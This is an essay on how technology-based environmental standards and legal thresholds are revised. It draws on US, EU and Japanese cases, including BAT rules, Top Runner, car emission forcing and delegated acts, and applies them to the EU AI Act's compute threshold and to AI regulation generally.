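Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made the best-known case against this approach in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985). They argued that uniform BAT rules waste billions of dollars a year by treating all plants alike, though some can reduce pollution far more cheaply than others and the same pollution does more harm in a crowded valley than on an empty coast. The rules also tend to be strictest for new plants, which gives companies a reason to keep old ones running. Regulators also have to gather extensive technical information about each industry, then defend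 their conclusions against companies that know more than they do.

For example, suppose two plants each emit 200 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to cut the total by 100 tonnes. Removing a tonne costs €100 at the first plant and €500 at the second. A uniform rule that makes each plant remove 50 tonnes would cost €30,000 (€5,000 + €25,000). Having the first plant remove all 100 tonnes would cost €10,000.

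Ackerman and Stewart proposed tradable permits to achieve this. The government would limit total emissions and sell permits for them, and companies would decide among themselves where to make the reductions. In the example, both plants would gain if the second bought permits from the first at any price between €100 and €500 a tonne. Congress adopted a version of the idea in 1990 for sulphur dioxide from power plants, and emissions fell at a much lower cost than in most forecasts.

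Trading works less well when it matters where the pollution comes from. People who live next to the second plant would get no cleaner air, which is a serious objection if the pollutant is mercury or benzene. The EU system instead handles differences between plants through emission ranges and derogations. These make the rules less wasteful, but each derogation takes the authority time to examine and gives the company something to dispute.

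Wendy Wagner defended technology-based rules on practical grounds in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000). An agency that sets a limit according to harm has to show how much of a substance makes people ill and trace the illness to its sources, and companies can dispute every step. Setting a limit according to technology only requires finding out what good plants achieve. An inspector can then compare a plant's measured emissions with the number in its permit. Companies in the same industry also know that their competitors face similar requirements.

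The history of toxic air pollutant regulation supports her argument. Under the health-based approach, regulators issued rules for seven substances in twenty years. Under the best-performer formula, they issued rules for nearly all the listed industries in about fifteen. American water regulators had a similar problem before 1972, because they had to prove that a particular factory had made a river too dirty, and they rarely could.

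The European results are harder to interpret. The damage caused by air pollution from installations under the directive more than halved in about a decade, to just under €100 billion in 2017, according to the European Commission. Power plants accounted for most of the improvement, and the evaluation attributes much of it to numerical limits that took effect in 2008 under an earlier directive. Those limits were also based on technology, but they did not change over time. The first BAT conclusions for steel affected only about 20% of the industry's processes. The conclusions for large power stations that burn solid fuel looked more demanding, and the Commission expected them to reduce emissions at about 72% of the plants.

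This is good evidence for Wagner's claim that clear, enforceable limits reduce pollution, but weaker evidence that regular revision adds much, partly because many of the revised limits had not taken effect by 2020. The long delays support Ackerman and Stewart's view that regulators struggle to gather the information they need. But a trading system still needs revision, because someone has to lower the cap on total emissions as controls become cheaper. Companies that paid for permits under the old cap have a strong reason to oppose lowering it.

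## Do moving environmental standards speed up innovation or slow it?

Under the Clean Air Act's best-performer formula, a company that installs a much better filter can help tighten the limit for its whole industry, including its own older plants, which gives it a reason not to install the filter. Whether a moving standard discourages invention in this way depends largely on how far ahead of current practice it is set.

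Best-available-technology rules require the performance that good plants already achieve. Japan's Top Runner programme bases its targets on the most efficient product on the market and gives every manufacturer several years to bring the average efficiency of its products up to that level. A technology-forcing standard, such as the one the US Congress set for car exhaust in 1970, sets a future deadline for performance that existing technology cannot achieve. Companies have innovated under all three designs, but mostly in ways that the rule rewarded.

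### Why a company might hide an improvement

Economists call it a ratchet effect when a regulator responds to better performance by requiring it from then on. Suppose a company with four plants finds a way to halve dust emissions at one of them and save €200,000 a year in fuel. Over ten years it would gain €2 million. But if the regulator then makes the lower emissions the limit, the company has to convert its three older plants, which costs €1 million each and saves no fuel, leaving it €1 million worse off than if it had done nothing.

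*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) describes some particularly strict American rules that tighten as technology improves. In areas that fail national air quality standards, a new plant has to be at least as clean as the cleanest technology in use in any state. One successful installation in Ohio can therefore raise the standard for a company that wants to build in such an area in Texas.

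The filter's manufacturer has the opposite interest, because a tighter limit forces more plants to buy one. A company whose plants are already clean may also welcome a limit that costs its rivals more. Polluters are therefore most tempted to hide cleaner equipment when they develop it themselves and none of them favors a tighter limit.

American car makers may have been in that position in the 1960s. Federal law then allowed only emission limits that existing technology could meet, so the companies could put off a stricter limit by not developing the technology to meet it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The lawsuit doesn't prove that they did, and it is hard to measure how often companies hide improvements, because a well-hidden one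 leaves no patent or emissions data. Popp mentions the ratchet effect but doesn't test it.

AI companies may keep better safety tests private for the same reason. But stricter testing requirements bring independent evaluators more work, so they benefit as the filter maker does.

### Scrubber patents before and after 1990

Popp's 2003 study examines scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. Most American coal plants begun after September 1978 had to remove 90% of it. In 1990 Congress repealed that requirement and introduced tradable permits, which the dirtiest plants needed from 1995. A plant gained nothing by removing 95% under the old rule, but under trading it could sell the permits it no longer needed. Popp therefore expected inventors to concentrate on cheaper scrubbers before 1990 and to work on more effective ones as well afterwards.

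The data cover 180 scrubbers from a government survey of power plants for 1985 to 1997, and American patents on sulphur dioxide control going back to 1900. An invention takes time to spread and later becomes obsolete, so Popp gave each patent a weight that depends on its age. In the main version, the weight of a patent *s* years after its grant is

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1))).

The first factor shrinks as the patent ages, and the second grows as the invention spreads. A patent's weight is 0.22 in the grant year, peaks at 0.48 four years later and falls to about 0.13 after twenty years. Adding up the weighted patents gives the stock of knowledge available when a plant installed its scrubber. Popp then estimated how this stock affected the scrubber's performance, allowing for other regulations and the price of low-sulphur coal.

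| | Patents before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in share of sulphur dioxide removed, per patent after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Saving in a scrubber's yearly running costs, per patent after four years | $4,077 | $6,445 |

The earlier patents had no statistically significant effect on removal. Each later patent had a small effect, but inventors obtained about 66 a year, which together raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points. Patent applications had peaked well before trading began, and Popp found no upswing after Congress passed the new law in 1990.

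The scrubbers show the same change. Of the 41 that plants installed under the 90% rule, 18 removed exactly 90% and only seven removed more. Of the 26 from the 1990s that were not subject to the old rule, 19 removed at least 95%. To check whether the older patents contained better methods that nobody had needed yet, Popp also assumed that inventions took 17 years to have their full effect. The older patents still made almost no difference.

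However, the 90% figure stayed in place until Congress repealed it, even though the Clean Air Act required a review of such standards every four years. Popp's study is therefore good evidence that inventors stop at a fixed number, but it provides little evidence on whether they hold back when they expect the number to rise.

It may also exaggerate the benefit of trading. Low-sulphur coal became much cheaper around 1990 because of railway deregulation, and plants could now use it instead of a scrubber. Those that still bought scrubbers may have been the ones with the most to gain from very effective models. The policy change was national, so no comparable group of plants stayed under the old rule.

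*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied the same technology and found that regulation stimulated invention more than public research spending did. It also found that companies responded to regulation they only expected. A regulator that announces its next limit early may therefore get some of the benefit before the limit applies.

### How Japan turns the best product into a target

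Japan had efficiency standards for appliances from 1980, but the government seldom revised them and set them mostly by negotiating with industry. It introduced Top Runner in 1999, after agreeing to cut greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol. The programme now covers 32 kinds of product, including cars, refrigerators and windows, according to Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*.

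For each kind of product, a working group measures the efficiency of everything on the market and finds the most efficient model. It adds the improvement it expects from new technology and sets a target three to ten years ahead, according to *Top Runner Program* (2015), an official brochure. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012) cites figures showing an average lead time of 5.6 years. Preparing a standard usually takes about a year and a half, compared with a median of six years for European BAT conclusions. Measuring refrigerators is quicker than studying foundries, and the most efficient model gives the negotiators a clear starting point.

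A manufacturer has to reach the target on average, weighted by sales. Suppose the best refrigerator of a certain size uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year and the group expects a further 5% improvement, so the target is 380. A company that sells 300,000 refrigerators using 360 and 100,000 using 440 has an average of

(300,000 × 360 + 100,000 × 440) ÷ 400,000 = 380.

The company complies, although a quarter of its refrigerators miss the target. Each efficient model it sells lets it sell more of the inefficient ones, so it has a reason to promote its most efficient models.

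The rules also weaken the ratchet because the working group normally leaves out models that rely on an unusual technology with a very small market share. A company can therefore launch a new technology without immediately setting the target for itself and everyone else. It could still gain by holding back a new model until the group has finished measuring, but it would lose sales in the meantime.

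Enforcement is mild compared with Europe's. The ministry can issue recommendations, name a company publicly, give it orders and finally impose a fine of up to a million yen, less than €10,000. Siderius and Nakagami say public shaming works well with Japanese manufacturers but doubt it would work as well with foreign or little-known brands.

Kim's figures show how much efficiency improved, compared with what the government had expected:

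| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

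The percentages aren't all comparable. For cars they refer to kilometres per litre, so a 48.8% improvement means about a third less fuel per kilometre. Kim's slides say that every category did better than expected, but the air conditioners in the same table did worse. Their target was demanding. The IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017) puts it at 3 to 4% above the best model of 2005.

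### How much of the improvement came from Top Runner?

Siderius and Nakagami point out that beating a target by a wide margin can mean the target was too easy. By 2002 at the latest, every desktop computer model on the market met a target meant for 2005. Computers were improving so fast that the best model at the time of the survey was soon ordinary.

Air conditioners offer better evidence, because the government set one target in 1999 and another in 2006, with a short gap between them. Arakawa and Akimoto (2015), in *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, compared the yearly improvement in each period:

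| Period | Yearly improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before Top Runner | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, working towards the 2004 target | 3.4% |
| 2005, between targets | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, working towards the 2010 target | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the target | 0.1% |

Manufacturers improved their products quickly when they had a target to meet and almost stopped when they didn't. If efficiency would otherwise have kept rising by 0.9% a year, Top Runner accounts for about three quarters of the improvement up to 2004. Manufacturers might have made some of that improvement a few years later anyway, which would also explain the pauses. But over the whole period from 1999 to 2013, efficiency rose by a little over 2% a year, more than twice the earlier rate.

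*Why Do Top Runner Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations Result in Large Positive...* (Kainou, 2007) found no improvement in cars' fuel economy in periods without a standard. Fuel economy got worse in the 1990s despite Japan's high petrol tax. Kainou argues that a manufacturer hesitates to spend heavily on fuel economy when a competitor can win its customers with a roomier car. A common standard reduces that risk because the competitor has to make a similar investment.

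Japan also used labels, public purchasing rules and tax reductions for cars, and these studies can't fully separate their effects. Better efficiency also doesn't prove that companies invented more, since they may have put existing technology into more of their products. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency, attributes a 9.5% rise in appliance makers' research spending to Top Runner and labelling, without separating their effects.

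The second air-conditioner target was also much more expensive than the first. Arakawa and Akimoto found no clear effect of the 1999 standard on prices, but estimated that the 2006 standard raised them by 19%, or about 21,000 yen for a unit sold in 2010. They calculated that the two standards together would save money by 2040, but that the second alone would cost 26,800 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Compressors and fan motors were close to their technical limits by 2006. A programme that automatically bases its targets on the best product available can therefore keep requiring improvements after the cheap ones have run out.

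### Forcing car makers to invent

In 1967 the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare said that emission control tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Congress imposed such regulation on the last day of 1970. New cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and 1976 models had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90%. The law didn't specify how to achieve these cuts, and nobody had a system that could achieve them.

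Congress let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could do this only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet the limits and the technology wasn't available. It had to decide within 60 days of an application.

Volvo applied in March 1972, followed by International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors. The agency also ordered eight other carmakers and several suppliers of control devices to provide their data, so it didn't have to rely on the applicants' view of what was possible. The records covered 500 test vehicles. Only one met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them.

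The EPA nevertheless refused the suspension in May 1972. It predicted emissions at 50,000 miles from readings at 4,000 miles, adjusting for wear, lead in the fuel and differences between prototypes and production cars. For General Motors, it estimated how cars without catalytic converters would perform if fitted with a type tested mostly on Fords. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, though larger manufacturers might meet the standards under certain conditions.

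The companies challenged the refusal in court. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the agency could count on progress before production started, but required it to justify its predictions. According to LexPlug's case summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the agency had to show that its method was reliable, especially where it departed from expert findings or where wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

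The judges thought a year's delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. They considered refusing the delay riskier, because if one of the big three missed the limits, the government would probably relax them at the last moment rather than shut the company down. Ford seemed to be ahead in the technology, but its cleaner cars would probably be more expensive and less pleasant to drive, so a late relaxation would put it at a disadvantage against companies that had done less. A technology-forcing deadline thus gives companies a reason to invest only if they believe the government will enforce it.

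The EPA reconsidered in its *Decision of the Administrator* (April 1973), and 1975 models had to meet intermediate limits instead. In early 1975, according to the Congressional Record, President Gerald Ford proposed freezing the limits for 1977 to 1981 at California's level in return for better fuel economy. Congress amended the law in 1977, delaying the 90% cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide target from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, so the cut due in 1981 was about 75%.

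Even the intermediate limits led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters in 1975. These used precious metals to turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA also had to regulate the fuel. In 1981 manufacturers introduced three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides and need electronic control of the air-fuel mixture. Congress got most of the reductions it had required, but five or six years late. The EPA later estimated that the 90% reduction cost about $746 a car.

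### What car makers and suppliers patented

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) identified 2,098 successful American patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress adopted stricter limits. They rose again in the 1990s.

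Lee and colleagues conclude that technology-forcing standards induced innovation. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), the journal version, reports that both car makers and their suppliers developed more advanced controls. This supports the idea that a strict standard attracts inventors who profit from other companies' need to comply.

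The fall in patents in the mid-1970s has at least two possible explanations. Companies may have lost interest as the government postponed its deadlines, or they may have settled on the catalytic converter and had less left to invent. Patent counts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they weight trivial and important patents equally.

Lee and colleagues measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the control devices. That cost also depends on what companies have invented, so it doesn't measure government pressure alone. They also found that American companies became more innovative relative to foreign ones. But the foreign companies sold cars or parts in the United States under the same limits, so the comparison doesn't show what companies would have done without regulation.

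A similar standard for AI would need a measure as clear as grams per mile. Congress could require a 90% cut in car emissions because the EPA could specify a test drive and measure the exhaust. A law requiring a 90% cut in how often models help with cyberattacks would first need an agreed set of test requests, and developers could then train their models to refuse just those requests.

### Old plants and old cars

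Congress applied the strictest sulphur dioxide rules to new power plants because it feared that refitting old ones would be expensive. But stricter rules for new plants make replacing an old one less attractive. Suppose an old plant produces electricity for €50 per megawatt-hour and emits 10 kilograms of sulphur dioxide. A new one would cost €46 and emit 8 kilograms, or €52 and 1 kilogram with a scrubber. With no scrubber rule, the company would build the new plant and emit 8 kilograms. If only new plants need scrubbers, it keeps the old plant and emits 10. If the old plant also needed a scrubber, at a cost of more than €2 per megawatt-hour, the company would build the new plant with a scrubber and emit 1.

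The judges in *International Harvester* saw the same danger with cars. If drivers disliked the 1975 models or found them too expensive, they would keep their older, dirtier cars longer. The court thought total emissions might even be higher than under the 1974 limits, but it had no measurements. To measure the effect, a researcher has to estimate when people would have scrapped their old cars, or companies closed their old plants, if the rules for new ones had been less strict.

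Many old plants were still polluting heavily when Congress changed its approach in 1990. The permit scheme began with the 263 dirtiest and expanded in 2000 to more than 2,000, including most existing plants. An old plant then needed a permit for every ton it emitted, which removed much of the advantage of keeping it open.

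## Who may change a legal threshold without passing a new law?

Congress wrote the 90% cuts in car emissions into the Clean Air Act, so any delay longer than the EPA's one-year suspension needed a new law. The EU also wrote its threshold for models with systemic risk, 10^25 operations, into the AI Act, but the Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it.

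### What counts as an essential element?

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration, and set out how Parliament and the Council can control its use.

The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the European Court of Justice has had to. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders because the Council had adopted them without the full legislative procedure. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, and covered where to land people rescued at sea. The court held that an element is essential if settling it requires political choices between conflicting interests, and it gave weight to the rights of the people on board. Judges decide this on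 objective grounds, so a legislature can't make a matter non-essential just by calling it that.

EU law limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. When the Commission introduced road tests in 2016, it let cars emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre in those tests for a few years, because results vary more on the road than in a laboratory. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had changed the limit, which was an essential element of the law that only the legislature could change. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, and left open whether the Commission had the power to make the change.

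The AI Act is legally safer than the car rules because it expressly allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold. However, the decision to reserve the strictest duties for models with "high impact capabilities" is probably essential. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would respect that decision, but a court might well annul a change to 10^30, which would in effect repeal the duties because no developer is likely to reach that level for years.

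Companies can successfully challenge delegated acts. Dyson challenged one on energy labels for vacuum cleaners because it tested them with an empty bag or container, and so did not capture the suction that rivals' machines lost as they filled up. The directive required labels to show energy consumption "during use". The Court of Justice treated that requirement as an essential element of the directive in 2017, and the General Court annulled the labelling rules the next year. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that the Commission adds to the AI Act would have to measure high-impact capabilities rather than something easier to test.

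### How Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act

Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720. To object, the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither can amend the act, so each must accept or reject it as a whole.

These majorities are hard to reach. In July 2022, members of Parliament voted 328 to 278 to object to a delegated act that classified some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments. The objection failed because it needed 353 votes at the time. Austria then challenged the act in court, and the General Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

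*Article 97* of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for the powers the Act delegates to the European Commission. Most of these powers last five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force stay valid. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

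### Implementing acts and guidelines

The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which make sure that a law applies in the same way everywhere but can't amend it. A committee of member states gives an opinion on the draft and can often block it. Parliament has no veto. One such act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), set up the AI Act's Scientific Panel. It lets the panel alert the AI Office to a dangerous model if a simple majority of members agree. Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for late technical standards, are also implementing acts.

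Guidelines are quicker still, because they need no vote outside the Commission. They explain how the Commission reads the law, and although courts can disagree, the numbers in them can matter a good deal in practice. Technology's Legal Edge says that under the guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that compresses a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must count the operations used for the original. Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office also proposed in guidance that a company modifying somebody else's model would take on the duties for systemic risk if its changes used more than a third of 10^25 operations.

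The 10^23 and one-third thresholds come from the Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act. The Commission can revise them without waiting for objections, and a developer can't safely ignore them, since the Commission also enforces the rules. The guidelines also give the developer some protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for price-fixing, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without good reason.

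The 2026 amendment moved some matters from binding acts to guidance. It withdrew the Commission's power to prescribe a template for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies gain flexibility, but those that wanted a form to fill in will be less certain that their plan is good enough.

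### What the Commission may change in the AI Act

| Article | What the Commission may change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment | New uses must fall within the eight areas already listed and be at least as risky as the uses there |
| 51(3) | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | Changes must keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art |
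| 52(4) | The criteria for designating individual models as posing systemic risk | The Commission may only specify and update them |
| 2(13) | Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | The other law must protect people at least as well |

The Commission can add a use to the list of high-risk uses only if it fits one of the eight areas. It could add the software that landlords use to choose tenants, for example, if that fits an area such as access to essential services, but it can't create an area for housing. To remove a use, it has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal wouldn't reduce overall protection. Only the legislature can change the list of banned practices.

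It is not entirely clear when the power to amend the high-risk list can first be used. Article 97 has conferred it since August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, from an independent online edition of the Act, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when Article 7 and the high-risk duties start to apply.

The European Commission's *Article 51* mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the compute threshold. The Commission can clearly raise or lower the threshold, and it can add tests of what models can do. It is less clear whether it could drop the presumption about compute altogether. It can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. Both routes reduce the harm from an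 outdated threshold, but they require a separate decision for each model.

### What the first yearly review found

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of high-risk uses and the banned practices need changes. By August 2028, the Commission must also consider whether to expand the eight areas that the high-risk list covers, and a general review of the Act is due by August 2029. No article requires a yearly review of the compute threshold, although the threshold will probably go out of date faster than the list of high-risk uses.

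The European Commission published the first of the yearly reviews, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Officials examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database of reported AI harms, drawn mostly from the news media. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. The data ended on 31 May 2025, so even the newest were nearly a year old when the report appeared.

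The Commission did not change the high-risk list. It found many incidents of political disinformation that didn't clearly match a listed use, and decided to keep monitoring them. Most governments it consulted thought it was too early for changes, because the high-risk rules didn't apply yet and nobody had experience with them. This is reasonable, but postponing the rules also delays the evidence needed to revise them.

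The review did find that the banned practices didn't cover intimate images made without consent or images of child sexual abuse. The amending regulation closed this gap two months later. But the legislature had started negotiating before the report came out, so the yearly review had little to do with the change.

### Does "shall" oblige the Commission to act?

Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts on the threshold, but only "when necessary". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* calls this a statutory duty, and "shall" does suggest that the Commission must change the threshold once it concludes that a change is necessary. But the Commission also decides whether a change is necessary, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that it had not committed to one by April 2026.

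If the Commission fails to act when the law requires it to, Parliament, the Council or a member state can take it to court under Article 265 of the treaty. They must first call on it to act and give it two months to respond. Sweden won such a case in 2015. A regulation on biocides, the chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date because it wanted to study the economic effects first. The General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, and that the Commission couldn't add a condition of its own.

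A similar case about the compute threshold would be much weaker, because Article 51(3) sets no deadline and is conditional. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may choose when to adopt such acts if the law sets no deadline. A court would probably intervene only if the Commission had accepted that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art and still did nothing. A spokesman came fairly close to accepting this in 2025, when he told Pinsent Masons that the threshold "should be adjusted over time", but that is a general statement about the future.

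The legislature can impose a firmer duty, as it did in the 2026 amendment, which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product law by 2 August 2027. This resembles the wording that Sweden relied on in the hormone case. Even under such a duty, winning in court doesn't itself produce the act. The Commission adopted the hormone criteria in September 2017, nearly four years after its deadline and 21 months after it lost the case.

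### How long would a new threshold take?

Suppose the Commission has decided to change the 10^25 threshold and already has the technical evidence. Its staff could take two months to draft the act and consult the member states' experts. The Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then needs perhaps another month to revise the text, get its departments to agree and translate the result before the objection period starts.

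| Step | Both institutions clear it early | Nobody objects | One institution extends the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the act and consult experts | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Public comment | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Revise, translate and adopt | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Objection period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publish and enter into force | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
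| Total | 5.5 months | 7.5 months | 10.5 months |

Only the objection period comes from the AI Act; the other figures are estimates. The act on gas and nuclear power suggests that the estimates are realistic. The Commission began consulting experts on that act on 31 December 2021 and published it six and a half months later, on 15 July 2022. This included a four-month objection period but not the usual public comment. An impact assessment would add several months to the estimates. Early clearance is unlikely for the compute threshold because governments care about the result. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

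At the rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete would grow about fourfold in 7.5 months and more than sevenfold in 10.5. A threshold that was right when drafting started could be noticeably wrong by the time it took effect, so the Commission would have to allow for future progress when setting it, as Japan does when it adds expected improvements to its efficiency targets.

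The Commission would still have had time to complete the procedure three times since it received the power in August 2024. Unlike some other EU laws, the AI Act has no emergency procedure that would let a delegated act take effect before the objection period ends.

Full legislation isn't always much slower than a delegated act. The Digital Omnibus on AI took a little over eight months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, whereas a delegated act would take about three and a half months from the equivalent point. But the omnibus faced an imminent deadline, and most EU laws take far longer.

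In the standard case, developers would get their first firm warning about five and a half months before the change, when the draft came out for public comment. That may be too little time for a developer that has already started training a large model. A lower threshold could also cover models already on sale, and providers have only two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model meets it. Article 51(3) doesn't require a transition period, so there would be one only if the Commission wrote it into the act.

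### How American agencies change a number

American agencies change legal thresholds by making rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish its proposal, let the public comment, respond to the important comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Companies can sue afterwards and agencies prepare for that, so the procedure may not be as quick as it looks next to the European one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average.

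Congress can overturn a rule by passing a resolution, but the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. A European-style objection by one institution would be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a law, and it struck down a statute that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision.

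The Constitution also limits the power Congress may give agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The only year it struck down laws for lacking one was 1935. Three current justices would apply the test more strictly, as they showed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

That case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telecommunications companies must pay into it. The law describes universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services", which the FCC has to redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical cap on the payments. The court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC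 to raise what was "sufficient" for the fund's purposes, and had specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should pay for.

An AI law would probably pass this test if it set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required an agency to revise it to keep covering the most capable models. That duty would closely resemble the FCC's duty to redefine universal service. A law that only authorized an agency to regulate "dangerous AI" would be more likely to fail.

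*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes the wording of the law more important. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. But if Congress has expressly left a decision to the agency, judges check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

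If a law covers "frontier models" without defining them, an agency that interprets the term to mean models above 10^27 operations can no longer expect a court to defer to it. If the law instead defines them as "those above a threshold the agency sets", the agency chooses the number and the court reviews only how it did so. For very large economic or political questions, the Supreme Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress, as it held in rejecting the EPA's plan for power stations in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). California's frontier AI law avoids most of these questions because an agency only recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to make them.

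### Adopting a private body's next edition

The objection is stronger when a law gives the power to a private organisation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that these private parties' interests could conflict with those of the people they bound. Private bodies may still advise an agency that makes the decision itself. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated how much money the fund needed, but the FCC could change the result.

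A dynamic reference makes each new edition of a private document binding, and nobody is in the FCC's position. Pennsylvania's workplace injury law told doctors to assess disability using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. Two new editions had come out since the law passed when a doctor assessed Mary Ann Protz, an injured school employee, and the result threatened her benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature had given the association no policy to follow and no procedure for hearing those affected. The association could have rewritten the guide so that almost everyone or almost nobody counted as disabled.

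The court accepted that a legislature may adopt a document that already exists, because legislators can read it before they vote. In 2018 Pennsylvania passed a law that named the guide's sixth edition. Judges in other states have been more lenient, especially where a professional body writes standards for its own purposes and the law uses them.

EU law has a similar principle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community couldn't give private bodies wide discretion over economic policy. Citing a dated edition of each harmonised standard fits this principle, because the Commission checks the text before it has legal effect. The principle also explains why the EU can't solve the delay in AI standards by giving legal effect in advance to whatever the standards bodies publish next.

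### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own limits

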